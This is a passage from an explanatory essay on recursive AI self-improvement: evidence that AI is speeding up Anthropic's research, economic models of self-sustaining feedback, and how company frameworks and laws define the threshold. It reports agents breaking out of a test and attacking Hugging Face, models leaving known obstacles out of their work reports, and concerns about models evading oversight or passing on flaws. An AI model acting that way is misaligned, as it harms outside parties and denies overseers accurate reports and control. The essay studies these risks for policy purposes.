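| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The third row is wider because it also covers choices such as how to model task difficulty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR thought most of the alternative choices fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

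Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

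METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic's pace doubled, AI would have added 0.8 times the old pace, and without AI the company would be moving at 1.2 times the old pace. If the pace rose to only 1.4 times the old pace, AI would have added about 0.3 times the old pace.

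The public data may have other explanations. In a comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), written after the assessment came out, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's progress had doubled in speed once before, in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so perhaps the same improvement in training reached Anthropic later.

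That would fit METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. It would not explain why METR thinks AI is the main cause now, but outsiders cannot see METR's reasons. Another forum user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores and found that they also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. The unreleased models make it hard to explain all the scores by the jump alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that the underlying pace had not changed.

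Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. METR kept control of its conclusions and disclosed where the redactions mattered, so its judgement still deserves some weight. However, readers can examine the benchmark trend but not the case for the 80%, so the claim that progress sped up is better supported than the claim that AI caused it.

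METR also found that AI could not yet make major, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs of such contributions. Under Anthropic's June definition, recursive self-improvement had therefore not started by October 2026, but the company's progress had probably already doubled in speed.

### Open questions and lossy self-improvement

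*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (summer 2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The questions had no answer key, and the papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power for each question, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

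Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since. Researchers might also undervalue an approach unlike the one in their own paper. Still, the result is compatible with METR's. If people supply the ideas and agents quickly do the engineering, a company can work much faster even though the agents would make no progress alone.

Agents can also choose their own research questions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent repeatedly chose a question and produced a finished paper without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop, which is easier to get into than a main conference, but rated their novelty low. Nobody compared these ratings with human decisions, and AI reviewers can be lenient towards AI-written papers, as the Red Queen Gödel Machine's reviewers were.

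Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks that such weaknesses will persist. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he agrees that models are becoming central to AI development, but expects progress to look more like a straight line than an explosion. An explosion, he argues, requires a closed loop in which each model brings a bigger improvement than the last and no efficiency is lost along the way. He gives three reasons to expect losses:

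- Agents are good at raising one score, whereas a leading model has to be good at many things at once. Lambert reckons that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last few per cent of performance, which has to come without damage elsewhere.
- Many copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas, and a few people have to direct them all. A researcher can find work for 4 agents, but few could think of 400 useful tasks a day.
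- People decide who gets the chips, and a company is unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth of computing power to AI models to use alone.

The second reason rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

When AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast, the whole job goes about 9 times as fast. Even with a faster AI, the job can't go more than 10 times as fast, because people still do the remaining tenth at the old speed. Anthropic cites this limit, known as Amdahl's law, and has already run into it, since people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

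The limit holds only while people keep that last tenth. If AI took over half of it, the limit would rise from 10 to 20. Lambert's forecast therefore depends heavily on whether models learn to choose good directions, and the study of next steps suggests that they are improving at this from a low level. Anthropic adds that great new ideas come years apart and most progress comes from trying things and fixing what breaks, which models already do well. If so, a model might not need much originality to keep progress going, at least for a few years.

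### When feedback sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Whitfill, Cunningham and seven other economists, tries to state exactly how strong the feedback has to be. It starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It uses A for algorithmic efficiency, so A doubles if a new method reaches last year's abilities with half the training compute. The paper estimates that A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

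Ȧ ("A-dot") stands for the speed at which A is rising, so Ȧ/A is its percentage growth rate. The paper calls acceleration self-sustaining if this growth rate is higher when A is higher, with outside inputs such as human labour held constant. This happens when the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A, written ε here, is greater than 1. In other words, a 1% increase in A has to speed up the discovery of further improvements by more than 1%. If ε stays constant,

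Ȧ/A = c × A^(ε−1)

where c is a constant. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(ε−1). If ε is 1.2, growth becomes about 15% faster with each doubling. If ε is 0.8, it becomes about 13% slower, and a company has to add people or chips to keep up its pace. This is a stricter test than whether each gain exceeds the last, because a gain can get bigger in absolute terms while it shrinks as a percentage.

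Scarce computing power lowers ε. Consider a simplified version with invented numbers:

Ȧ = c × L^0.5 × K^0.5 × A^0.2

Here L is the amount of research work that people and AI do, K is the number of experiments they can run, and the last term is how much past discoveries directly help new ones. Suppose doubling A also doubles L, because more efficient algorithms allow more and better AI researchers. If K stays the same, ε is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and growth slows because the AI researchers must wait for chips to test their ideas.

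Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies two such obstacles. A fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments, and training each new model may take months. But better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for experiments and training. If doubling A doubled the number of experiments that the same chips could run, K would rise too, ε would be 1.2, and growth would accelerate without new chips. How much this helps depends on whether small experiments are informative. If researchers have to test ideas on models near the largest size, they may use the saved computation to run bigger experiments instead of more of them.

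In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) applied similar reasoning to METR's estimate. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. A model's abilities depend on both algorithms and training compute. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth in abilities. If total growth doubles and compute still supplies the same amount, algorithms have to improve three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in the formula above, tripling the speed with the same number of experiments takes nine times as much research work.

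Cotra estimates a range of 4 to 9 times for this step, then raises it to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. The agreement is only limited evidence that these figures are right, because the result depends heavily on the exponent for labour. If algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast, an exponent of 0.7 implies less than 4 times as much research work, while an exponent of 0.3 implies about 21 times as much.

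Her argument also implies that AI has to help more and more just to sustain the new pace of progress, since new ideas keep getting harder to find and the number of human researchers grows slowly. Cotra warns that this help could compound very quickly. But a doubled pace does not establish that ε is above 1. AI could have raised the growth rate only once, and the scores since October 2025 are too few and too noisy to rule that out. A further rise in the growth rate, without a matching rise in people or chips, would be much better evidence that ε is above 1.

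Whitfill and Cunningham consider the link from more capable models to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the model. They list several things that might make an acceleration fade, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and conclude that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR similarly found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would clearly stop progress from speeding up further.

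### Whether human direction removes the danger

METR disputes the idea that AI companies still have some time because the danger begins only at full autonomy. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, it objected that the company's argument overlooked a large acceleration before full automation (METR, 2026). If a company releases a new generation of models every six months instead of every twelve, outside testers have half as long to study each one, whether a person or a model chose the experiments.

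Flaws can also pass from one model to the next while people are in charge. Anthropic worries that the occasional misaligned behaviour of today's models could compound as they build their successors. This only requires a model to write code or training data that nobody examines closely. One employee said of days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change to its code. In a test on past incidents, this check would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. A Claude reviewer may also share the blind spots of the Claude that wrote the code.

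The case for the opposite answer is that people who direct the research can still stop it. OpenAI's staff set the priorities and decide whether to train, pause or release a model. After a group of its agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Whenever the work has to wait for a person, that person has a chance to notice a problem. In a fully autonomous lab, only computing power would limit the pace. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that building such a system was probably the worst idea in human history, partly because AI works so much faster than people.

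METR's own findings give this side some support. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, although it thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Faster research had not made the models themselves very dangerous by then.

But a pause on one model may shift work to others. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, researchers' use of computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but they shifted about 85% of that to other models. People also need to see what they are approving. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that the company was becoming less able to rely on reading its models' written reasoning to check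 their intentions.

Partial automation can probably bring the dangers of speed and inherited flaws. Losing the ability to stop the process is a bigger danger under full autonomy, as long as people in a partly automated lab still understand the work well enough to know when to stop it. In one hypothetical lab, AI designs and trains each new model alone, but staff test it for three months before anyone uses it. In another, people choose every project, but the lab trains a new model every month and nobody reads most of the code. Only the first lab meets Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement, but the second may well be more dangerous.

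## How safety rules draw the line

Cases like these two labs are why people argue that the definition of self-improvement matters for safety. The argument has two premises:

1. Duties to test a system, secure it, report on it or stop developing it apply only once the system meets some definition.
2. Different definitions put the same system on different sides of the line.

If both are true, the wording of a rule decides which risks anybody has to deal with.

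### Three definitions and four cases

Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ in what they require. The definition from the *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project at the American nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, requires a system that can improve its own architecture, training or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, and that then uses the improved version to make further improvements. Anthropic's definition from June 2026 requires a system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one sign of recursive self-improvement is a model that makes progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months.

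| Case | Institute for Security and Technology | Anthropic, June 2026 | OpenAI's fivefold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's agent rewrites its scaffold every Friday and gets better at rewriting it | Yes, if the gains are large enough | No | No |
| AI designs and trains each model alone, and staff test it for three months before anyone uses it | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| People choose every project, and the lab trains a new model every month | Unclear | No | Yes, if each model is a full generation better |
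| A chatbot trains a small language model for a user | No | No | No |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions give opposite answers for the two labs in the middle rows. OpenAI gives the example of a new generation every four weeks, and a lab that tests each model for three months before using it to build the next can hardly work that fast.

The chatbot in the last row is a real example from Conitzer's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could, and it did the whole job from that one request. When he asked for a better model, it tried various improvements, apparently with some success. The result was far less capable than the system that made it, so none of the three definitions applies. But a law against AI systems training AI models without human help would have covered this experiment, which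 anyone can do at home.

The popular definition is close to Anthropic's. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, describes recursive self-improvement as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. The article also reports an OpenAI employee's statement that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI running the experiments under human direction. This falls outside the definition because people are still directing the AI.

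### What OpenAI's labels require

The premise about duties is less secure. OpenAI's April 2025 framework links a label to a duty most explicitly, and OpenAI was still using it to rate models in November 2026. It covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and "AI self-improvement", which OpenAI defines as the ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. Each has a High and a Critical threshold.

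A model reaches High in self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what they had in 2024. The specific requirement at this level is security controls that meet a set standard, mainly to protect the model from theft. High in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misuse before outside release, and against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. OpenAI treats High self-improvement as an early milestone, by which it should have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical.

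In mid-2026 OpenAI reported that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached the High tier for self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that on 17 November the company placed GPT-6.2 Astra in that tier and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below it. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI called Astra the first High model it was "deploying externally". That wording leaves open whether a model used only inside the company reached High earlier.

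It is hard to tell what the new label changed, because this family of models was already under stricter rules. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated the previous Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, which required safeguards even for use inside the company. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, monitored all its tool use, and made it pass an alignment test before staff could use it. OpenAI adopted these measures because of hacking, but they also help against an AI research assistant that misbehaves.

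The duties that come with a High rating for self-improvement also don't cover all of the danger. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A model that does this while helping to train its successor could pass on a flaw unnoticed, and protection against theft would not prevent that. OpenAI also added more monitoring and alignment checks. Mowshowitz credits the company for giving the rating openly and calls these steps "not nothing", but doubts that they would be enough when it mattered most.

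At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the company had not yet worked out what those were. OpenAI therefore both writes the standard and decides when it has met it, which ends the halt. The same clause applies to cybersecurity, and in its first test, with Astra, it delayed development but did not end it. OpenAI determined that the model might reach Critical, tightened its controls, paused noncompliant work until it met them, and released the model on 3 September. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports this as an escalation in both abilities and safeguards.

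Another clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. Under its own conditions, OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge for itself that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

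OpenAI's rules attach duties to the term "self-improvement", but the company can adjust those duties and sometimes acts without applying the label. For example, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after a break-in by its agents, not after a threshold was crossed.

### A fivefold speed-up for several months

OpenAI describes a Critical model as "capable of recursively self improving", which it equates with fully automated AI research. It accepts either of two signs. The "leading indicator" is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The "lagging indicator" is a model that causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", and sustains that pace for several months. Neither sign requires full automation, since people could still direct a superhuman agent and choose the projects in a lab that works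 five times as fast.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the threshold fires too late, that OpenAI certifies itself, and that nobody can measure the signs. To test the first objection, suppose that "several months" means six. At five times the old speed, six months bring

5 × 6 = 30 months

of progress at the 2024 pace. The critique says roughly three years, which is slightly too high on these assumptions. But it also assumes, to be charitable, that the speed jumps straight from normal to fivefold. If it rises steadily over a year instead, the average during that year is three times the old speed, which adds 36 months of progress. The condition would then be met after 18 months on the calendar and five and a half years' worth of progress. A model could become dangerous in some other way long before that.

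The leading indicator is supposed to come earlier, but the critique argues that a model that already outdoes the best human researchers is not an early warning. OpenAI could answer that the High threshold provides the early warning. That is reasonable as far as preparation goes, but reaching High doesn't oblige the company to slow down.

The critique illustrates self-certification with OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.5. Outside groups, including the American and British governments' AI institutes, tested the model's biological and cyber abilities, and another, Apollo, tested for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). No outside group tested self-improvement. Judging its own models gives any company a conflict of interest. Anthropic, for instance, was preparing in November 2026 to list its shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, as Salvaggio notes, and a finding that it had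 to stop developing models would have been extremely expensive.

The complaint about measurement is partly that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or say how to establish that two of them are equivalent. Its own example is ambiguous. It announced o1 in September 2024 and o3 in December, about 14 weeks apart, but the full release of o1 and the release of o3 were about 19 weeks apart. One fifth of the gap is therefore under 3 weeks or nearly 4, depending on which dates are used. The word "causing" is also hard to apply, because new chips or better data may account for some of the speed-up.

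OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) suggests that the company has made more progress on the lower threshold for self-improvement, High, than on the upper one, Critical. The card has sections on the evaluations OpenAI used for Critical biological and cyber abilities, but under self-improvement it has a section on the evaluations for High and none headed Critical.

The critique also argues that a fivefold acceleration might go undetected because the data are so noisy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated how fast the algorithms for the first stage of training improve, and its 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range. But this argument is in tension with the critique's complaint that fivefold is too high, since a smaller change would be even harder to detect. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so they can't settle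 whether the company has passed a twofold threshold, but they are all well below fivefold.

As a replacement, the critique proposes a halt when METR's "time horizon" reaches two months, as judged by an independent body. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Two months is about how long a good researcher needs to produce a paper that a leading conference accepts. The horizon was doubling roughly every three and a half months, which by the critique's estimate left about two years to prepare. This proposal is much more concrete, but it also needs careful wording. Two months could mean about 350 working hours or 1,460 hours on the clock, and the choice would shift the halt by roughly two doublings, or seven months. Someone would also have to build and score test tasks that take people two months each.

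No one who replied on the forum defended OpenAI's threshold. One reader wanted development to stop immediately, because each new model makes a later pause harder. Someone responded that stopping now would be ideal, but that a line set in the future would be easier for people to accept politically.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the problem of evidence

Other companies have also used both speed and automation, with different numbers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version from March 2025, and Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year had these thresholds:

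| Company | Automation | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Five times the 2024 pace for several months |
| Anthropic | All the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, within one year |
| Google DeepMind | All the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Substantially faster than historical rates |

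The automation thresholds range from matching the most junior researcher to outperforming the best. A model that could do everything an entry-level researcher does, and nothing more, would meet Anthropic's threshold but not the other two. The speed thresholds are hard to compare because their baselines differ. METR used benchmark scores to find a doubled pace at Anthropic, while the company's similar-looking old threshold was based on growth in "effective" training compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms.

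Google DeepMind also describes the danger differently. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes it as warning that people could misuse models that accelerate AI progress, which could lead to "the unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". That description fits a thief or a reckless rival, but it doesn't fit well when a company's own model passes a flaw to its successor without anyone intending harm, although Google DeepMind covers deceptive models under another heading.

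Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development in any field, not just AI. METR reviewed this argument in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had found that people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

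METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It recommended a larger survey with finer answer options and evidence that would give earlier warning.

The review suggests that wording doesn't decide everything. METR and Anthropic applied the same standard to the same model and reached the same answer, but they would probably have disagreed if they had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. A precise threshold is not much use if the company tests for it with a weak survey. Better wording would still have helped with METR's other objection, that the argument did not account for a large acceleration before full automation. A survey that covers only whether the model can replace researchers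 will miss a model that makes them twice as fast, however many people answer it.

### What the laws count

Self-improvement plays a much smaller part in the laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and publish a report when they release a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The law sets no threshold for self-improvement, but it requires developers to assess the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

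New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure of 10²⁶ and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers similar duties but only 72 hours to report an incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American figure. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, lists self-improvement and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models among the possible sources of a loss of human control.

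OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both the California law and the EU code. The section on loss of control lists "self-improvement" and "autonomous self-improvement" as separate sources of risk but defines neither. It then describes three tiers of ability. A model in the top tier outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably rule out an escape from human control. The tiers don't mention the speed of research. A model that made OpenAI's research five times as fast but was easy to monitor would be Critical under the *Preparedness Framework* but might not reach the top tier of the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

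The governance framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models in some cases, when the risk is that a model gets around oversight. A company could use an unreleased model for months to build the next one, and feedback between generations would begin with that internal use.

Training compute is becoming a worse measure of what a model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. If Kaplan counts operations the way California law does, those models fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic would still have a large developer's duties if it had trained even one model above 10²⁶ operations, but it would not have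 to report separately on each smaller model.

Successful self-improvement makes this worse because one of its main products is better algorithms, which let capable models fall below a fixed compute limit sooner. If algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient every year, as Whitfill and Cunningham estimate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today will need only 10²⁵ in about two and a half years. If AI doubles the pace of that progress, the same drop will take about 15 months.

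Changes to the scaffold don't count towards the limit. AIDE², for example, improved its research agent without training anything, so it added nothing to the total. But the EU code requires a developer to update its report on a model if new tools, further training or more computing during use materially change what the model can do. OpenAI also treats its test results as a minimum, because better scaffolds may later get more out of the same model. These provisions apply to the company that made the model. They don't cover the shop when its agent rewrites its own code, because no developer has released anything and the shop is not a frontier developer.

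In November 2026, nonprofits in California sued five groups of AI developers. According to EconoTimes' summary, they sought a court order that would, among other things, stop AI systems from "autonomously conducting or directing research" into more capable systems. The developers could say that they already comply if "autonomously" means without any human involvement, but the order would stop work that happens every day if the word covers an agent that runs experiments for a few hours after a person has approved the plan.

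### Other ways to draw the line

The Institute for Security and Technology used an $875,000 grant to start its project because nobody had agreed on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. It expects recursive self-improvement to arrive gradually, through improvements to models, tools and the code that connects agents. It wants to identify thresholds that people can act on and settle who must be told when a system crosses one. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development, and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

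A configuration is the arrangement of model, tools, evaluator and people. Asking about configurations is a good idea because the same model can be harmless in one and worrying in another. Astra fixing the shop's tax bug needs no special rule, but Astra editing the tests used to decide whether its successor is safe probably does. The Institute's definition includes changes to a system's code, so it can cover a scaffold that rewrites itself, which a compute limit cannot. Its weak point is the word "meaningfully", because a series of small gains might not include any that qualify.

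A Chinese proposal replaces the single line with five levels. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, criticises OpenAI and Anthropic's proposals for regulating by what a model can do and neglecting the loop around it. Its levels are:

1. Ordinary help with research and development, with no extra restrictions.
2. Automatic optimisation towards a fixed target, which has to run in isolation and keep logs.
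3. Systems that propose hypotheses and change their own structure, with limited resources and compulsory outside tests.
4. Systems that do most of the research and development, which need a special licence and continuous audits.
5. Full recursive self-improvement, which nobody may develop without supervision, and for which every experiment needs international evaluation.

The proposal also requires human approval for every major change and prevents any one system from controlling every step, so the system that proposes a change does not judge it. Under the proposal, the bounded systems are at level 2, and control over the evaluator counts as a danger in itself, which it does not under a rule about speed. But the levels don't account for scale. The shop's agent would be at level 3 as soon as it edited its own control code, and the shop would have to pay for outside tests of a program that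 fixes tax bugs.

A safety rule that measured speed and autonomy directly would not need the word "self". METR did this for speed when it assessed Anthropic. For autonomy, a company could record how much of its research runs without a person and how often people reject an AI system's proposals. The rejection rate matters because approval can become a formality. Conitzer compares this to a judge who hardly ever overrules a program's "high-risk" label for a defendant. People who reject 20 of every 100 proposals are evidently still making decisions, but if they reject none for six months, an inspector would have to find out whether the proposals have become very good or nobody is reading them.

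Regulators could go further and set limits on the harm a system may cause rather than on its abilities. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Such limits are more principled, as the paper argues, but harder to apply, especially to self-improvement, where the harm would come through a later model that nobody has built.

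### Whether anyone knows what to regulate

Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, doubts that people can yet think clearly about the outcomes of recursive self-improvement. In October 2026 he took part in a working group at an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead. One member declined because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions, including better cybersecurity, a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI, and a requirement that the AI not take over most of the universe with space probes.

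The participants soon found that they had to define the term. They had to decide whether it applies when people still do some of the steps, which already seems to be happening, and whether it applies when people only supply chips and approve proposals. Conitzer thinks the disagreement went deeper, because the participants imagined different results. Some expected a much stronger version of today's AI that stays mostly on computers. Others expected AI that runs factories and robots but still thinks in ways people can follow, or AI whose ideas people could not understand at all. Better cybersecurity is a sensible condition for proceeding if the first outcome is expected, but it is nearly useless for the last. He concludes that there is no clear framework for these questions, and he wants one before anybody proceeds.

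His article also explains why rivals need a shared definition. Suppose two companies each decide whether to start the process. Starting gives a company a benefit of 1, and each process started does expected damage of r to each company. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2r, and if neither does, each gets 0. When r is 3/4, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, because starting makes each better off by 1/4 whatever the other does, but if both start, each ends up at −1/2. When r is 1/4, both gain from starting, and when r is 3/2, starting is a mistake even for a selfish company.

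The result changes if a second process adds no further danger, for example because such processes either always end in disaster or never do. When r is 3/2, a company whose rival has started gets −1/2 if it also starts and −3/2 if it waits. If the rival has not started, the company gets −1/2 by starting and 0 by waiting. Each company therefore does best by doing whatever the other does, and both are better off if both wait than if both start. The reasoning behind OpenAI's clause about rivals is similar, since the clause relaxes a safeguard when another developer has already created the risk.

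The companies can wait for each other only if each can tell whether the other has started. That is hard when automation grows a few per cent at a time and each company has its own definition. Conitzer points out that there may be no sharp decision in reality, but that people could create one by clearly defining a red line. Like a speed limit, the line could be useful even if its exact position were somewhat arbitrary.

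### Wide and narrow definitions

Defining self-improvement as any lasting change that a system helps to make to itself is too wide, because it includes GEPA's prompts and every note that the shop's agent saves. If a thousand shops each had an agent that rewrote its instructions once a week, a regulator would receive 52,000 notices a year and could easily miss the one that mattered. A narrow definition catches too little, since full autonomy in a strict sense may never arrive, and the fivefold threshold could take five and a half years' worth of progress to trigger.

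How wide a definition should be depends on what the rule that uses it requires. Keeping a log and the previous version of an agent takes little effort, so a rule that requires it can cover nearly every system that changes itself. Stopping development is very expensive, and companies will fight or evade a rule that demands it on weak evidence. Other requirements, such as an outside review that takes some weeks of staff time, fall between the two. A single definition would be too wide or too narrow for most of these requirements.

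An outside review of an AI company could begin when either speed or autonomy passed a modest level, such as twice the earlier pace or half of research tasks done without human help. The monthly lab would meet the first condition and the autonomous lab the second. Because METR's estimates varied so widely, a twofold threshold would sometimes trigger by mistake, which is tolerable for a review but much less so for a halt. The reviewers would need access to unreleased models and the company's logs. Otherwise, a company could stay under the limit by using its best model only internally and releasing new ones less often.
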